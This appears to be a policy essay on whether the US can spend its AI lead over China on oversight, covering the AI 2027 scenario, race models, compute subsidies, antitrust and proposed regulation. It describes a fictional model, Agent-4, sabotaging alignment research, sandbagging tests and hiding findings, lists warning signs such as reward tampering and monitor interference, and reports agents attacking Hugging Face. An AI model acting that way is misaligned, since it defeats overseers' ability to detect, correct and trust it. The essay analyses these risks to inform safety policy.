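*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a country using up its lead. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. AI then speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25-fold, so the company makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress each month. DeepCent's speedup is tenfold.

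In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. The team wants to go back to an older model, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. A committee of company and government officials has to decide. In one ending the committee keeps going and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone, while in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

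The slowdown begins with an investigation of Agent-4. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, multiplying its alignment expertise by five. They question copies of Agent-4 that can't communicate with one another, and the copies give contradictory answers. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read a model's inner workings and hidden this from them. They shut it down and train a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

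By December the lead is gone. Safer-2 arrives in January 2028 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. It is also aligned, because the researchers could try many training methods and read the models' reasoning to see which methods had failed.

The slowdown therefore delays OpenBrain by about three months, although its lead was only two (own arithmetic). It avoids falling behind because the American government intervenes. The President uses emergency powers to transfer most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. American cyberattacks, and the threat of them, also slow DeepCent by about a quarter. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold.

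The scenario can't show that a pause would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they wrote this ending to find a plausible way for humans to stay in control. The alignment breakthrough in January is an assumption. Slowing down also doesn't make the Chinese model safe. DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix.

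Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't recommend this ending as a plan. They have worked out in the most detail how to use up a lead, yet they would prefer not to depend on one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

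A single company might have even less lead to spend. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, so it could slow down by only a month before one of them caught up, unless something made them all slow down together.

### Spending early or saving for later

Oversight is easier to learn while models are weak, because their mistakes usually do limited damage and people can still follow much of their work. Some preparations, such as training researchers, securing data centres and agreeing on rules, also take a fixed amount of time. *AI 2027* illustrates the risk of starting them too late, since OpenBrain enters its crisis with only about ten experienced alignment researchers who have access to the model.

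However, much of what researchers learn from today's models may not apply to later ones, which is why Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023. For example, a method that catches careless cheating may fail against a model that has information about how its supervisors work.

The main reason to wait is that AI could make each month of safety research more productive. If safety research sped up 20-fold, as AI research does with Safer-1 in *AI 2027*, two months would produce more than three years' worth of ordinary progress (own arithmetic). But people still have to check the results, and in the same scenario they need several days to check what Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, does in one. If checking limits the pace, two months of AI-assisted research may produce little more than two months of ordinary research. The researchers would also depend on AI systems they had reason to distrust.

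A late pause also uses up more of the lead. In Gan's model, it sets the leader back more than twice as far as an equally long pause at the beginning, so it would have to improve safety correspondingly more to justify waiting. It might, because researchers could then study the systems they are worried about.

The lead may also be gone by then. If AI took over most research in two years, a lead shrinking by just 0.125 months per month would lose three spare months before they were needed. In *AI 2027*, the gap shrinks from six months to two in about 14 months, or roughly 0.3 months per month. A country that planned to keep three months in reserve would by then be a month short, with nothing left for the slowdown (own arithmetic).

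A government that doubts its companies can protect their models has a reason to spend its lead early. If a rival catches up steadily through its own work, every month the leader spends early shortens its later lead. But if the rival steals the leader's best model, most of the lead disappears however much the leader has saved, so the leader loses little by having spent some of it beforehand. Better security would still be worth more than spending early.

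The government can use parts of its lead at different times. A tenth of development compute would be enough to run experiments with debate and AI-assisted review now, and developers would make up most of the delay once they got the chips back. The government could save most of its spare months for pauses when AI systems do much of the research, but it would be unwise to count on having more than one or two months left by then.

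### Signs that should start or stop the spending

A few months is too short to finish the research on oversight, but it could be enough to find out what is wrong with a particular model and retrain it.

Anthropic has described a procedure for this on its alignment research blog. Researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods. If they find a warning sign, such as the model tampering with its own rewards or pretending to accept its training, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of the fine-tuning and try again. If each attempt took three weeks (our assumption, for illustration), three spare months would allow about four attempts.

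In *AI 2027*, the first warnings come from two tests. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. Probes also suggest that it is processing ideas about deception when its task gives it no reason to. Each result has an innocent explanation, and probes often raise false alarms, so OpenBrain's leaders hesitate until a leak makes the problem public.

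A government could prevent such hesitation by deciding in advance which signs require a halt. These should include evidence that an AI system is hiding results or interfering with its monitors. They should also include changes in how a company works, such as letting a model run the security systems meant to contain it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. Some halts could turn out to be unnecessary, but three spare months would cover about eight pauses as long as OpenAI's 11-day one in September (own arithmetic).

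Spending should also stop if the measured lead shrinks towards the reserve, provided the fall appears on broad tests over several weeks and not just after one strong Chinese release. It should stop, too, if the extra time isn't helping. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of human-level AI, recommends constantly assessing whether the project is on track to solve alignment. Under Anthropic's procedure, researchers who keep failing in the same way change their plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable.

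If that happens, a country shouldn't return to full speed, because it would be building more powerful systems that it knows it can't control. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer, instead allows for a coordinated pause of more than four months or letting a competitor overtake. If China didn't join the pause, it would use up a four-month American lead.

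The hardest case is when strong evidence of misalignment appears and only the reserve is left. A lead protects a country only if the country controls its AI, so strong evidence that a model is working against its developer would justify using the reserve. A single ambiguous test would justify only a short halt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of small flaws in a model that people can still correct, but it isn't true of a model that is working against its developer.

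A country in this position could also trade some of its lead for a joint slowdown. The deal in *AI 2040* depends heavily on companies sharing their research openly. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the EA Forum, acknowledges that this would mean giving up a large part of America's lead over China. Unlike a unilateral pause, the deal would also slow China, but the US would have much less to offer if it waited until its lead was nearly gone.

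## Who can spend a lead held by competing companies

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but few have led for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder).

The national lead of about six months is the gap between China and whichever American company is ahead. If that company holds back a typical record-setting model for seven more weeks of checks, there is about an even chance that another American model will have passed it by the time it is released. A company's own lead may be longer than seven weeks, because Epoch counts models, and the model that takes the record may come from the same company. Even so, a government that plans to use three months of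 lead is probably counting on a longer lead than any single company has.

### What a company loses by paying alone

If the leading company gave a fifth of its development compute to oversight, the middle estimate of what oversight requires, it would be delayed by 1.7 months. That is slightly longer than the seven weeks a typical model stays on top, but less than a third of the national lead (own arithmetic, assuming compute grows fivefold a year).

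Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio of nine to one. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so he thinks the American developer's research is only about 1.9 times as fast. The American developer could still give up about 70% of its compute and match the Chinese company's speed (own arithmetic, assuming equal models and equally good use of chips). But it couldn't give up any without falling behind an American rival that has as many chips.

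If the company adopts costly oversight anyway, the United States keeps nearly all of its lead over China, because other American companies keep advancing the frontier. But the most capable models then come from companies that spent less on checking them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that should accompany more capable models, and its 2026 revision ties pausing to having a significant lead. A company whose models usually lead for only a few weeks will seldom meet that condition. Anthropic has argued that close rivalry between countries weakens safety, and its policy is decent evidence that rivalry between companies does too.

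Companies have still slowed down on their own. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model for six weeks. Anthropic may have felt able to delay because its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in late November. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These are real sacrifices, but six weeks is much shorter than the months of delay that the spend-the-lead claim is about.

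### How a lead turns into safety

The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be so powerful that finishing first matters enormously. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

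A smaller race model with the same elements shows how a leader can use its lead to be safer (own derivation, with invented values). Two companies, a leader and a follower, each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that their AI causes no disaster if they win. Full safety sets a company back 12 months, and a level of s sets it back 12 × s months. The company that is ahead after these delays wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the leader wins safely, the follower gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

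Suppose the follower starts L months behind. To overtake, it has to choose a safety level just below s − L/12, and that is also what the win would be worth to it. If it accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays only if e × s is greater than L/12, so the leader keeps its place as long as its own safety is no higher than

s = L / (12 × e)

If second place is worth nothing (e = 1), a leader seven weeks ahead can choose a safety level of up to 0.13, and a leader six months ahead can choose one of up to 0.5. If second place is worth half as much as first, both limits double.

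When a leading company has several followers, the one that imposes the lowest limit determines how careful the leader can be. An American leader is about six months ahead of China but perhaps only seven weeks ahead of its closest American rival. The American rival therefore sets the limit, unless it minds losing only about a quarter as much as the Chinese company does. In this model, the national lead adds no safety until something removes the pressure from the American rival.

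Adding companies usually makes that pressure worse. If the companies' abilities were spread randomly over a fixed range, the average gap between the top two would be a third of the range with two companies and a sixth with five (own arithmetic).

All of this depends on the race having a finish line. If Arbel and Tokson are right that it doesn't, second place is worth almost as much as first, and even a small lead allows a lot of safety work. Many people at the leading companies seem to think first place is worth much more than second.

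### What rivals know, and what followers do

*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another. A company that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how many precautions it has to drop to get ahead. But a 2022 working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager finds that publishing capabilities reduces the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

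Nobody knows which description fits the American companies better, and they already learn a great deal about each other from public benchmarks. The disagreement still matters when designing inspections. Inspectors could confirm that a company has done its safety checks without publishing how capable its unreleased models are, and this would be sensible under either theory.

A bigger lead can also make the follower more careless. In the small race above, a follower that gets nothing from second place ends up with no safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in the laboratory, where participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because people playing a game are very different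 from companies with boards and lawyers, but it agrees with the theory.

How much the follower's carelessness matters depends on whose AI could cause a disaster. If only the winner's AI is dangerous, the country should want the leader to be careful and far ahead. If any developer's AI could do serious harm, a longer lead makes the leader safer but its rivals more dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before their model was released, which suggests that a model can do damage even if its developer hasn't won the race.

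### Subsidising the compute

A government could itself pay for oversight by making compute cheaper for developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and find that it can backfire.

Each company in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. More compute for safety improves the odds that its AI causes no disaster, but better performance worsens them, because a more capable system is harder to make safe:

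odds of no disaster ∝ (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

Here α and β describe how much safety and performance improve with extra compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling the compute used for each multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, as in one of their examples, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5 (own arithmetic). Among identical companies, cheaper compute therefore makes AI safer only if θ is less than α/β.

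This is a problem for the idea that America's abundant chips are enough to ensure oversight. If checking gets harder quickly as models improve, giving every company more chips makes the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does. For scalable oversight, whether more chips help depends almost entirely on θ.

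Subsidising a single company can make a disaster more or less likely, depending partly on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the company gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about its rivals and use its subsidised chips for safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, and when θ is high enough, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody. Backing the most careful company can also raise the risk. If it is only a little more careful than its competitors, they may cut corners to keep up, and its extra care may not make up for the risk they add.

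Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, so the claims are not proven. The model also assumes that companies choose only once and that the prize has a fixed size. If companies value better AI for its own sake, even a huge subsidy might not persuade them to spend enough on safety. I trust the warning about modest subsidies more than the promise about enormous ones, because the warning depends only on companies reacting to one another.

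A better-designed subsidy would fund only oversight, but a company could respond by moving its own chips from oversight to development. Suppose it uses 6% of its compute to check its models, and the government gives it another 10% for the same purpose. If the company put its own 6% back into development, the subsidy would add only four points of checking (own arithmetic). Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a company gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety. Inspectors would need to check that the company kept its commitment.

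A government could afford the oversight. At the middle estimate, it costs about $6 billion for a $25 billion training run, or about $30 billion if five companies each did one (own arithmetic). Money can't make up for delay, though. A company that receives free chips but must wait three months for a review still loses three months to a competitor that doesn't wait.

### One national project

Merging the leading companies' frontier work would remove the leader's American rival. In the small race above, a leader competing only with China could raise its safety level from 0.13 to 0.5. The slowdown in *AI 2027* relies on a similar step, in which the President moves the trailing companies' chips to the leader.

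Kumari reports that Sam Altman named two major risks from AI: people losing control of it, and one person or company having too much power. Merging the companies into a national project would reduce the first risk by increasing the second. It would also remove the outside comparison that lets people notice when one developer is doing badly. After the Hugging Face attack, customers and officials could ask why similar incidents at other companies had been less severe.

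In a milder version, the leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that leaves the race in return. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, which finds that a leader has reason to do this. The bargain works only if the two are not too close, so it would not suit American companies that overtake each other every few weeks. The gap with China is wider, but the US would have to give up part of the lead it is trying to protect.

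Nothing the Trump administration has done so far points towards a single project. Its policy leaves each company to supervise itself.

### An agreement among competitors

Amodei asked in September for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. If they all slow down together, none of them loses its place. But companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from agreements that limit competition.

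Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the first lawsuit, which claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

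Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Altman also said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption to act on safety.

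Kanter is probably right about the kinds of cooperation that use little of the lead. Official guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and sharing a newly discovered jailbreak looks similar. Mondaq's article points out that this guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which are the agreements that would use up the lead. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

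Even a legal agreement would be fragile, because a company that quietly broke it could take the lead within weeks. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company, with badges, laptops and the same access as employees, to check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

Such evaluators may not be independent. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the whole plan would protect established companies. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, close to the $250 million that Scott Alexander's 1% of a $25 billion training run would come to (own arithmetic), so Anthropic is paying for more than a token check. But it also chooses and pays the evaluator, as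 companies do with their financial auditors.

### What the White House accord requires

The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed on 29 September. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

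- controls during training and deployment that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unauthorised access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December. Minimum standards for the controls and a first board review are due by 31 January 2027.

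The accord's one important strength is that it sets the same terms for several direct competitors at once, so a company that hires an auditor doesn't fall behind the others if they hire auditors too. But those terms are light. No layer requires a company to give a fixed share of its compute to oversight, to wait before using a new model, or to review the work that a model learns from. The accord therefore fits the claim that modest rules barely reduce the lead, and it uses almost none of the lead to supervise work that people can't check.

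### A law for every American company

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective way to slow down, because regulation would also cover those that refused to cooperate. He wanted voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

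His second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

The waiting period is the part that would cause months of delay. If it stopped all of a company's development, each wait would set the company back two to three months. A six-month national lead with three months held in reserve would cover one such wait in a year, but two would take four to six months (own arithmetic). The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. It would be far longer if the rule counted every small update as a new model than if it counted only a new pretraining run.

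On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. This matches the delay to the danger better than a fixed number of days does. But nobody can say in advance how long the proof will take, so a government couldn't check beforehand whether its lead was long enough, as it could with Amodei's 90 days.

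David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He is right about costs that don't depend on a model's size, such as hazard tests, which add a far larger share to the cost of a small training run than a large one. A law could exempt smaller developers, as California's and New York's largely do. But it would then also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates also consider risky. This gap matters less for spending a national lead, because the lead rests on the few companies at the frontier.

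A law would still bind only American companies. Amodei accepts that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would move ahead. ChinaTalk is more optimistic. It estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind now, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead without eliminating it, and that the US could regulate alone.

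Amodei would still like China to share the burden of oversight. He ranks possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI, through tests before release, to a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He wants any deal to be verifiable or so limited that cheating wouldn't give one side an overwhelming military advantage. This condition seems right, but it also means that the easiest agreements wouldn't slow anyone down.

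The main obstacle in Washington is that the President doesn't want to give up any of the lead. Trump has rejected a slowdown on the ground that America must stay ahead, and his administration has repeatedly turned down calls for broad federal legislation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks explaining that with a lead of just six to nine months over China, "every month counts". His estimate of the lead is reasonable. If every month counts, that is a reason to keep a large part of the lead in reserve, but a weak reason to reject a rule that delays companies by a few days. It is also no reason to let each company decide for itself how much risk to take with a lead that the whole country relies on.

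Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

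Existing law may reach the companies first. The FTC is investigating several of them, and a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether current liability law can make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Its report is due 120 days after its creation on 4 October 2026, or around 1 February 2027. Liability applies to every company at once and needs no agreement among them. It would make companies less afraid of being undercut by a careless rival, provided that courts can trace the damage to that rival and that it can afford to pay.
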